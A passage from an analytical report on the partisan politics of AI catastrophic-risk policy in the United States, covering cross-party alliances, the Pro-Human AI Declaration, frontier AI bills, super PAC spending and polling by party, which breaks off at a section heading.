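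Reformers on the right responded to the backlash by organising separately. Smith (2024), a former Trump White House official, told a Senate committee that he and conservative and law enforcement groups had created their own coalition, built on "commonsense conservative principles". This coalition could defend the First Step Act to Republicans without a progressive partner. Left and right still work together, however. Princeton School of Public and International Affairs (2025) describes a recent set of joint principles from conservative and progressive organisations.

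All this evidence is about laws and politicians. It doesn't include a long series of polls like Gallup's on climate, so we can't use it to measure how far Democratic and Republican voters moved apart on prisons.

### Do supporters recruit across party lines?

Even when famous people from both parties endorse a cause, most of its active supporters may come from just one. In *Reaching Across the Aisle*, Page and Ruebeck (2025) tested whether such supporters try to recruit people from the other party. Their 2023 experiments included about 20,000 people, or 21,000 according to J-PAL's *Climate Action Outreach by Democrats in an Online Network in the USA*.

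Page and Ruebeck first recruited 8,937 Democrats who believed that humans cause most climate change, and gave each a chance to email Congress about it. Some heard that if they sent an email, the researchers would invite later participants to do the same. Others heard that later participants would learn about the email only after making their own decision. A control group heard nothing about other people.

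| What Democrats expected | Share who emailed Congress |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody else would know | 31% |
| Others would learn of it after deciding | 44% |
| Others would get an invitation before deciding | 47% |

Most of the increase came from knowing that somebody would find out. The last three points, which barely reach the usual standard for statistical significance, came from the chance to recruit others.

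To see whom the Democrats wanted to recruit, the researchers asked 1,023 of them who had emailed Congress to make 20 choices each between telling a particular stranger about the email and directing a few dollars to carbon offsets. Participants were 54 percentage points more likely to tell a fellow Democrat when doing so could still influence that person than when it couldn't. When the stranger was a Republican, the difference was 42 points. Participants were therefore about 27% keener to recruit fellow Democrats than Republicans, even though they knew that every stranger accepted human-caused climate change.

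In a separate sample of 197 Democrats, 97% said a bipartisan climate movement would be more effective than a Democratic one.

Part of the reason was that participants correctly predicted that invitations would have less effect on Republicans. They guessed that invitations would raise emailing by about 6 points among Democrats and 3 among Republicans. When the researchers delivered real invitations, the increases were 5.8 and 2.1 points. Many participants also expected Republicans to dislike them. When allowed to hide their own politics, participants revealed them to 91% of Democrats but to only 34% of the Republicans they could still influence.

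The effect on Republicans was smaller in absolute terms but about the same in proportion to how many would have emailed anyway. *Reaching across the aisle* (Page and Ruebeck, 2023), an earlier draft, gives the increases as 23% for Democrats and 25% for Republicans. Far fewer Republicans were close to acting, so recruiters who want the most emails will still do better with Democrats, and a movement that recruits this way will become steadily more Democratic.

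The paper's 2023 draft found no sign that Democrats' dislike of Republicans made them less willing to recruit Republicans. The 2025 version concludes that it did, because Democrats still preferred to recruit other Democrats when they expected equal success with either party. That conclusion depends on ruling out other explanations across several experiments, so it is less secure than the basic gap.

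Page and Ruebeck suggest either reducing hostility between the parties or building parallel movements on the left and right. Criminal justice reformers had already taken the second approach. Page and Ruebeck's result may not fully apply to AI, since the participants were all white, mostly affluent Democrats, and the issue studied, climate change, was about as partisan as an issue can get. But if most volunteers in a campaign on superintelligence came from one party, adding a few names from the other to its signatory list would do little to change whom those volunteers recruited.

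### Research on mixed lobbying coalitions

Political scientists have studied larger numbers of mixed coalitions, but have mostly measured their influence on policy, not whether an issue became partisan. Robin Phinney, in *Strange Bedfellows* (2017), examined lobbying on American social policy, especially the 1996 welfare reform. She argues that dissimilar groups gain influence by working together, partly because they can pool what they know. Geoffrey Lorenz, in *Prioritized Interests* (2020), studied which bills congressional committees choose to consider. The table compares their findings with those of Junk and Dwidar.

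| Study | Outcome | Kind of mixture | When it helped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phinney | Influence on US social policy | Groups with different members and aims | When partners brought different knowledge or contacts |
| Lorenz | Whether a committee considered a bill | Range of interests backing the bill | Broadly backed bills were more likely to get attention |
| Junk | Lobbying success in five European countries | Different types of interest group | When the public was paying attention |
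| Dwidar | Whether US agencies adopted recommendations | Varied organisations, and partisan mixture | Varied organisations helped; bipartisan ones did not |

Only Dwidar's study separates variety in the types of groups in a coalition from a mix of political leanings. A business, a church and a union may impress a committee together even if all three lean the same way politically. Lorenz's result also concerns an early step in the legislative process. The Kids Online Safety Act won committee approval but did not reach the president.

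A bill that is cheap, popular or harmless will attract varied supporters and will also be easier to pass, so some of the apparent benefit of a mixed coalition may come from the bill itself.

### Conditions that separate the cases

| | 2008 advertisement | 2019 economists' statement | Criminal justice alliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parties at the start | Far apart | Even further apart | Both mostly tough on crime |
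| Support on the right | A former speaker | Former officials and academics | Organised groups, Republican states, later the president |
| Koch network | Opposed climate laws | Opposed climate taxes | Helped to pay for the alliance |
| Demand | "Action" | A carbon tax with rebates | Specific changes to sentencing and prisons |
| Outcome | No climate law; the gap kept widening | No carbon tax; the gap stayed wide | A federal law and many state laws, then a partial backlash |

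The alliance that succeeded began before the parties had taken opposite sides on the issue, and its conservative members had their own organisations and their own reasons for joining. It also divided the opposition's potential funders. The economists' statement made a specific demand and still failed, so a specific demand is evidently not enough.

The superintelligence statement of October 2025 resembles the criminal justice alliance in its timing, since neither party had a settled position on a ban. Otherwise it is closer to the climate efforts, because few of its conservative signers hold office, no conservative state has tried a ban first, and its opponents are rich.

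Three cases can't establish which of these conditions matters most, because the criminal justice alliance had nearly all the advantages at once. The cases are also hand-picked. People remember Pelosi and Gingrich because the pairing was odd and ended badly, and the First Step Act because a bipartisan law under Trump was a surprise. There may be many alliances that kept a dull issue from ever becoming partisan without producing a famous advertisement or a backlash, and just as many signatory lists that nobody noticed.

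## Can the allies agree on policy as well as on the danger?

Newt Gingrich had agreed only to "action" when he appeared with Nancy Pelosi, so he could campaign against a climate bill weeks later. The alliance on AI has a similar weakness. Its members agree that the danger is serious and have helped to stop bills they dislike, but few of them back the same law.

Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, a socialist senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats as an independent, spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. At the event, organised by the Future of Life Institute, both warned of catastrophe and attacked the power of AI billionaires, but they called for nearly opposite policies on China.

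### A declaration with 33 principles

The assembly promoted a declaration that the institute had published in March. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that about 90 people met in a New Orleans hotel in January to agree on it. They included church leaders, union representatives, progressive organisers and pro-Trump media figures, and they did not know who else was coming until they walked in. The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, said corporate interests usually came to dominate such meetings.

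| Heading | Number of principles | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | Operators must be able to shut down powerful AI promptly |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No government bailouts for AI companies |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Companies must test chatbots for effects on suicidal thoughts before release |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI |
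| Responsibility and accountability | 7 | Criminal penalties for executives in some cases |

Bannon, Susan Rice and Glenn Beck signed the declaration, as they had the 2025 statement. So did parts of the left that had not signed the earlier statement. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, names the American Federation of Teachers, the consumer group Public Citizen, the Progressive Democrats of America and the former presidential candidate Ralph Nader. On the right, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders signed as organisations. The web version of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) now lists 908 individual signers and 313 organisations.

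Nguyen reports that 94% of participants approved even the least popular position in the text. That is close to unanimity on any one principle, but not necessarily on all 33. Suppose that 94% of people approve each principle, and that their view of one has no connection with their view of another. The share who approve all of them is 0.94 multiplied by itself once for each principle:

| Number of principles | Share who approve all of them |
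| --- | --- |
| 1 | 94% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 54% |
| 33 | 13% |

The true share in New Orleans was surely much higher than 13%, because the other principles had at least as much support as the least popular one and the objections probably came from the same few people. But many people will sign a long text only if they can agree to it loosely. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) only "agree with the spirit" of its principles.

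The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, an arm of the largest American union federation, endorsed the spirit of the declaration's principles in a separate statement and added eight policies of its own, including broader collective bargaining and stronger copyright protection. Some conservatives would probably have refused to sign if the declaration itself had demanded more bargaining power for unions.

Loose agreement may also explain why Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, a surprising name near the top of the list, signed the declaration. He did not sign the 2025 statement, yet one of the declaration's 33 principles repeats its demand for a prohibition on superintelligence almost word for word. He may have changed his mind, or he may like the spirit of the declaration more than that principle.

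### Sanders and Bannon on the same stage

The assembly's speakers came from an even wider range of American life. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) lists Republican senator Marsha Blackburn; Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus; the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco; the actor Ashley Judd; and Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic.

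The timing made the event newsworthy. That weekend the heads of several AI companies had endorsed slower development, and on the Monday Donald Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax". The table summarizes the two main speakers' positions, based on Curi (2026), *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, and Shepard and Birnbaum (2026), *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*.

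| Question | Sanders | Bannon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is the danger? | AI smarter than humans could escape human control | Praised Sanders's summary of the risk |
| What about China? | Trump should negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI | Cut China off from American chips and technology |
| Who should act? | Congress | Trump, by executive action |
| What is wrong with the companies? | A few of the richest people make nearly all the decisions | They want the public to carry the risk while they keep the profits |
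| What about Trump? | His ignorance of AI is "truly embarrassing" | Has "quite a different opinion" of him from Sanders |

Both China policies answer the main argument against slowing down. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, told CNN that weekend that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Sanders wants to get China to stop as well, while Bannon wants to make it harder for China to catch up. In a debate, a Democrat can use Sanders's answer and a Republican can use Bannon's, but the difference makes it harder to write a law.

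The two policies don't strictly contradict each other. The United States signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union while restricting technology exports to it, and a China short of chips might be keener on a mutual pause. But each country would need to check that the other had stopped, presumably with inspectors and regular contact between experts. Bannon wants to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem", which would make such contact very difficult. He also gave no sign of wanting the quarantine as leverage for a treaty.

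Their disagreement about who should act is partly about speed. Bannon said that legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while", and events in the autumn supported him. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the Trump administration already in effect required companies to get approval before releasing their most advanced models. Its AI task force had also given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Congress had passed nothing comparable, but a president could reverse the administration's measures as easily as Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order.

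Bannon and Sanders were cordial. Bannon told the audience that they were trying to rise above partisanship "and we have to". Huddy and Yair's experiments suggest that such warmth reduces dislike between partisans more than agreement on policy does. But Sanders had just insulted the president, whom most Republican viewers support, and that probably weakened the effect.

### Adding subjects and adding detail

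Lengthening a text can enlarge or shrink a coalition, depending on whether organisers add subjects or details. The declaration added subjects to the 2025 statement, such as children, monopolies and AI personhood, which gave parents, unions and churches their own reasons to sign. A bill adds details, such as which official decides and what happens to a company that disobeys, and each detail gives somebody a reason to leave the coalition.

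The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from three members of the House, shows how much detail a law needs.

| | 2025 statement | Declaration | SAFE AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides whether an AI system is safe enough? | Scientists, with public support | The same for superintelligence, plus independent oversight of other AI | The Commerce Department |
| What can happen to a company? | Not stated | Legal liability, and sometimes prison or fines for executives | The government can block a model, and third parties can claim for harm |
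| What happens to state AI laws? | Not stated | Not stated | Stronger ones stay in force |
| Who has put their name to it? | Tens of thousands of people | 908 people and 313 organisations | Three members of Congress |

The last row exaggerates the loss of support, because anyone can sign a statement but only members of Congress can sponsor a bill. The other rows show more clearly why support would shrink. A progressive who was happy to wait for scientific consensus may not want a Trump appointee to judge when AI is safe. A libertarian who signed out of concern for civil liberties may not want government evaluators stationed inside private companies.

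The alliance faced such a choice in June 2026 over the Obernolte–Trahan draft, the Great American AI Act, which offered federal safety rules in return for preemption. In *The Flood*, Leicht writes that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is connected to the Public First election network, ran ads against Trahan. The ads did not discuss the draft's safety rules, and one ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

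Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks the campaign resulted from who was in the alliance. He calls the coalition that formed against the 2025 moratorium "almost impossibly broad" and very good at mobilising against deregulation. But most of its members, including unions and child-safety groups, would never give up state laws in exchange for narrow rules on the most advanced AI. He worries that a politician who cares about safety but disagrees with these groups about copyright or jobs will now avoid the subject.

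Megan Garcia, an ally whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot, told Curi that parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act. Her position is reasonable for someone whose aim is to protect children, but it leaves little room for the bargains Congress usually makes to pass laws.

The groups that rejected the draft were betting that a better offer would come, and the terms did improve. All three of the main bills in December leave stronger state laws in force, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The bills also give the government more power over AI companies. Meanwhile, however, Republican sponsors became harder to find.

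### Which Republicans sponsor the bills?

Sponsoring a bill is a stricter test of agreement than signing a declaration. Sponsors can't claim to support only the spirit of the bill, and a primary opponent can quote any clause against them. Sponsorship still doesn't require much commitment, though. The Kids Online Safety Act had 76 co-sponsors, and they failed to get it to the floor.

The table covers five proposals on advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act appears twice because its sponsors changed along with its text.

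| Proposal | Democratic side | Republican side | Main idea | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Richard Blumenthal | Josh Hawley | Federal testing of advanced AI before release | Introduced in September 2025; not law |
| Ban on superintelligence | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar | None at the announcement | Prohibit development | Announced in September 2026; not law |
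| FRONTIER Act, July text | Lori Trahan, Scott Peters, Suhas Subramanyam | Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin, Erin Houchin | Audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, with limited preemption | Trahan has since revised it |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan | None formally | Outside evaluation, without binding federal safety standards or preemption of stronger state laws | Before Congress |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | None | A licence before release | Introduced |
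| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs | Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies and possible limits on AI progress | Discussion draft |

The first version of the FRONTIER Act had the most even split of sponsors between the parties. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists three from each. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that this version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for the most advanced models, while mostly leaving states free to regulate how people use AI.

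Trahan's revision dropped the preemption of stronger state laws, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new text, though Trahan has said she is still talking to him. Republican support may have depended on preemption, which Obernolte had backed since 2025. But the revised bill came in the last weeks of a Congress, so it may also lack sponsors because nobody has had time to recruit them.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three main bills in December. It is also the only one with a Republican backer, although the strictest bill might be expected to have the narrowest support. Under the bill, the Commerce Department's AI centre could limit how fast the capabilities of companies' systems grow and require a set level of human oversight. The oversight requirement would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. The bill would give officials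 a way to slow progress towards superintelligence without prohibiting it.

Maloy, a Utah Republican, joined Jacobs and Beyer in releasing an outline on 19 November, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Her support makes the proposal bipartisan but is weak evidence of what other House Republicans think. The outline is also a discussion draft, which is easier to support than a bill that might soon get a vote. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, a long time at the current pace of AI development.

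A ban on superintelligence fares worst. Bannon and Beck signed a call for one in 2025, but when Sanders announced his bill on a stage he shared with Bannon, it had no Republican sponsor. Hawley is the only Republican senator sponsoring any proposal in the table, and a bill will need at least seven Republican votes in the Senate.

Agreement among sponsors is not enough to get a bill to a vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. One, apparently the FRONTIER Act, would require audits and incident reports from developers of advanced AI. Like the Kids Online Safety Act, these bills will expire in early January if Congress does not pass them.

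### Separate election committees for each party

Campaigners who raise money for elections keep the left and the right apart, which is almost the reverse of what a signatory list does. Their main tool is the super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. Public First, a network that favours AI safeguards, has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans, and so does its main opponent, Leading the Future.

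| | Public First | Leading the Future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Stronger safeguards | Light regulation under one national rulebook |
| Prominent donors | Anthropic | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman |
| Democratic committee | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Think Big |
| Republican committee | Defending Our Values | American Mission |

The arrangement lets each committee sound like a loyal partisan. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found a Think Big advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA". Another advertisement promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". A signatory list is meant to show people names from both sides, but these advertisements work best on viewers who see only one of them. They may win support for AI policies in both parties, but they don't show voters that the parties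 agree.

Having a committee for each party doesn't guarantee even-handed spending either. Leading the Future gave $10 million each to its Democratic and Republican arms, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). But Citation Needed's running tally showed the network had spent about $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans.

Nearly all of that $8 million must have gone into the June primary for New York's 12th District, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future could claim to have beaten its target, and safety campaigners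 could say that the winner agreed with them. By late June, groups that favour safeguards had spent nearly $28 million nationally and their opponents $22 million (Fortune, 2026).

The industry's network did badly in the November general election. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Public First described the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

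The results were not obviously good for a cross-party alliance, though. According to a count Stan cites, most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost. Democrats won both chambers, so many of these candidates would probably have lost without any AI money. But their losses leave Public First with fewer friendly Republicans in the new Congress than it had hoped, just when its allies need Republican votes.

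Broader tallies don't separate AI from crypto. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, combined the two industries' super PACs and found that their side had lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called. The super PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, adds that their long list of victories came from seats their candidates were always going to win.

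### Objections to the alliance

Some people on each side will object that appearing with an opponent makes him respectable. When a teachers' union signs a declaration with Bannon, it suggests to its members that he is someone they can work with. That could help him in fights over immigration or elections, where the union thinks he does real harm. Conservatives can make the same complaint about helping Sanders or a union leader.

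The organisers reply that AI has to come first. Javorsky said that people in New Orleans kept telling her they would not have "the luxury of debating all of those other issues" if they got this one wrong. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, gave a more practical reason. She said her union can put only so much pressure on lawmakers by itself, but joining with other unions, religious groups and some political opponents might make those lawmakers nervous.

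Javorsky's argument is persuasive to anyone who thinks a catastrophe is likely and fairly close, but not to someone who doubts the danger. Weingarten's argument depends on the alliance winning something. The allies also still want to beat each other in elections. The day before the assembly, Weingarten told Curi she hoped Democratic politicians would give safety as much weight as innovation, which she thought would help turn the tide in the election. A Republican invited to share the stage could reasonably wonder whether the event was meant to help Democrats.

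Another complaint is that rich funders have manufactured the alliance. The Future of Life Institute chose the guests in New Orleans, kept the guest list private and planned to spend up to $8 million on a related advertising campaign. In electoral politics, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's non-profit arm. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) lists Anthropic and OpenAI among donors who gave over $180 million to promote their preferred policies. At the assembly, Sanders told AI executives to stop funding super PACs that target supporters of regulation, and Bannon attacked "the oligarchs", although their own side of the argument also benefits from an AI company's money.

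The institute and Public First are separate organisations, and the institute cannot campaign for candidates because of its charitable status. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show who took part in New Orleans, told Nguyen that "no one is going to engineer a pro-human movement" and that people could only inspire one. Weingarten said that her union and the institute had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it". Javorsky cited a February poll in which at least 69% of voters supported each of the principles tested.

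The poll is the weakest part of this defence. Few people will tell a pollster that humans should not stay in charge of AI, so wide agreement that they should doesn't show that a movement exists. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute's separate statement is better evidence, since an organisation that existed only to lend its name probably wouldn't have added eight demands. The organisers probably did create this alliance, in the sense that many of its members would never have met without them, but the members already had grievances, including job losses and the deaths of children.

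The most serious objection to this strategy is that its populists may not have equal influence in their own parties. Casar leads a large group of House Democrats and is sponsoring the ban with Sanders. Bannon holds no office, and in September both the president and the Republican speaker opposed what Bannon had endorsed in 2025. If Democrats adopt the ban while Republican leaders reject it, the alliance will get votes from only one party, despite having a famous supporter on each side.

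Alan Minsky of the Progressive Democrats of America said in March that he could not foresee political opposition to the declaration from the left or right. Trump's "hoax" remark six months later was about the companies' call for a slowdown, not the declaration, but it shows how optimistic Minsky was. Casar was still hopeful in September, telling Curi that "we are closer than ever to breaking the dam".

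Some powerful Republicans have worked with the organisers on narrower problems. In March 2026 Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, directed state agencies to work with the institute to train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from AI companions. Johnson said in September that Congress would "potentially" need to impose guardrails, though he ruled out a moratorium. The Republicans who have sponsored bills on the most advanced AI are mostly little-known legislators like Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin and Maloy. None of those four was among the signers the institute promoted in March or the speakers Curi named before the assembly.

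## Is opinion on AI risk dividing by party anyway?

In 2026 majorities of both parties wanted the US government to keep AI under human control, but Democrats were more worried about AI and more dissatisfied with what the government had done. The partisan gap ranged from zero to about 25 points, depending on the question. Where pollsters repeated a question and published both parties' answers, Democrats had become more sceptical of AI relative to Republicans. Some of that shift happened before the superintelligence statement of October 2025.

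### Questions that pollsters have repeated

A change between two polls shows a trend only if the pollster asked the same question of similar people. Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation, has repeated three questions about AI in this way. The first pair of figures below comes from Anderson and Bishop's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), and the others come from Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). A negative gap means that more Republicans than Democrats held the view.

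| View | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 points |
| | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 point |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI | 2024 | 54% | 70% | −16 points |
| | February 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | −1 point |
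| | February 2026 | 65% | 53% | 12 points |

Republicans used to be the more worried party, by about 15 points in both 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). In June 2025, a survey of 5,023 adults found the parties nearly tied, but they were moving in opposite directions rather than reaching a consensus. Concern among Democrats had risen by 20 points since 2021, while concern among Republicans had fallen by nine points since 2023.

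Pew asked the question again in June 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited, up from 50% a year earlier, but it breaks the figure down by age, not by party. The question is about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" (Pew Research Center, 2026), so someone could be concerned because of homework or job applications without ever having thought about extinction.

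The 29-point swing on government regulation is the largest in the table and probably has the least to do with AI. Joe Biden was president in 2024 and Donald Trump in 2026, and people tend to trust a government run by their own party. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, but only 36% trusted their own country.

A change of president doesn't explain the third question as easily, because the companies didn't change owners. But many of them moved closer to Trump. In the Harris Poll's reputation ratings of well-known American companies, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024. By 2026 the gap was 12 points, according to Axios (2026), and it had also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X.

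Anthropic had a difference of only one point. The Washington Times (2026) reported that earlier that year the administration had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The public may therefore be judging AI companies partly by their relations with the president. But The Harris Poll first rated Anthropic in 2026, so there is no earlier rating to show whether the dispute changed its standing with either party.

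Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% in a year. This was the largest drop of any political group, though Republicans remained the most trusting.

None of these repeated questions mentions superintelligence or loss of control. The answers show the parties moving apart on AI in general, which is a reason to expect a similar split on catastrophic risk but doesn't establish one.

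### Rules, and who seems to be proposing them

The most detailed figures on views of AI rules by party come from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a group that campaigns for regulation. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026. The table shortens the survey questions, but AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives their full wording.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
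| Support the government's current testing of advanced AI before release | 56% | 65% | −9 points |
| Support a formal safety review that White House officials were considering | 64% | 66% | −2 points |
| Support a whistleblower bill from a named Republican and a named Democrat | 68% | 70% | −2 points |
| Support a bill in Congress to require safety tests | 72% | 72% | 0 points |
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show control | 84% | 83% | 1 point |
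| Prefer a formal review like that for new drugs to light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
| Prefer a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation | 73% | 56% | 17 points |

The poll included about 350 Democrats and 340 Republicans, so a gap of less than roughly ten points could be chance. But the 21-point swing from the first row to the sixth, among the same people, is hard to explain by chance. Both questions are about the government checking advanced AI before its public release. The first describes something Trump's government was already doing, while the sixth attributes the idea to unnamed "officials" and compares it with drug approval. In the carbon-pricing experiments, people also liked a policy better when it came from their own party. AIPI didn't assign these wordings at random, so other differences between the questions may have contributed.

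The whistleblower question is close to a real-world test of joint endorsement because it names Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat. Answers to it showed almost no partisan gap, but the same was true of the question about safety tests, which named nobody. Bipartisan sponsors may therefore have no gap to close on proposals like these.

The fifth row comes closest to a party breakdown of support for the superintelligence statement, and it shows almost no difference between the parties. However, AIPI asked people to agree or disagree with a sentence and gave no argument against it, which usually inflates agreement. The sentence also leaves out who would enforce the rule. When AIPI described a ban on building more powerful AI until research showed it was safe, the parties differed by 17 points. When the alternative to the ban was mandatory safety measures rather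 than no regulation, only 26% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose the ban. Most people who prefer a ban to no regulation evidently want some regulation but would accept less than a ban.

Other pollsters found the same mixture of agreement and division. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May, in which 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. In this poll, age mattered more than party, as 66% of voters under 30 chose protection, compared with 88% of those 65 and over.

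In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adult citizens whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said yes. Its report, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), fairly describes the demand for regulation as bipartisan, since more than half of each party agreed, but there was still a 24-point gap. Answering "too little" is partly a criticism of the people in office, so a Republican who wants strict rules might hesitate to say it about a Republican government.

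### Worry, speed and China

The parties are further apart on how serious the danger is than on whether it exists. In an AIPI poll, 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans agreed that there was a serious risk of losing control of AI that Congress should address. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". This difference could matter a good deal, because people who feel strongly about an issue are more likely to contact a legislator or change their vote over it.

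Two polls on the speed of AI development look like evidence that opinion is quickly dividing by party. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. In late September, a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, put the shares at about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

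The nine-point and 25-point gaps come from different pollsters, so comparing them doesn't establish that the gap grew over the summer. YouGov draws on volunteers who join its panel, while NORC recruits from a random sample of households, and the two may reach different kinds of Republican. The questions also followed different earlier questions in each survey. Republicans may well have become less worried about speed, but confirming it would take a second poll by either organisation.

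Voters divide by party more on some questions about China than on others. In the May Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. The gap was much smaller when AIPI asked about shared safety standards, which 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans favoured. AIPI also found that 61% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans supported restricting the sharing of AI technology with China, Russia and other adversaries.

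These answers fit the disagreement between Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon in September. Sanders's treaty matches the Democratic preference for coordination, while Bannon's technology blockade would appeal more to Republicans, who prefer to act alone. Export controls have majority support in both parties, so Bannon's position may win support more easily. NORC found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call competition with countries such as China highly important. In the Politico poll that Goddard summarised, Trump's voters likewise stood out for wanting to keep the lead.

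### Which party do people trust on AI?

Neither party clearly owned the issue before the midterms. The results varied mostly with the answers that pollsters allowed.

In April, a Fox News poll pressed 1,001 voters to choose the party that would handle AI better, and Democrats led by 51% to 46%, within the margin of error (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). In mid-September, Republicans led by 42% to 40% in a New York Times/Siena poll, and AI was the only issue in that poll on which they led (Rothschild 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Two weeks later, Democrats led by 42% to 29% in a Quinnipiac University poll, and the remaining voters saw no difference or gave no opinion (*Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*, 2026). Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* also gave Democrats a significant advantage that month.

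NORC offered "neither" as an answer, and about four in ten adults chose it. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans said their own party was better on AI. In the Fox News poll, which didn't offer "neither", 84% of Republicans picked their own party. Many of them were presumably expressing general party loyalty rather than a view about AI.

This uncertainty is good news for campaigners who want to keep the issue from becoming partisan, but it may not last once voters think about particular leaders. The Annenberg survey asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was still very large, though it was the smallest of the eight. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

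### Did Republicans move with Trump?

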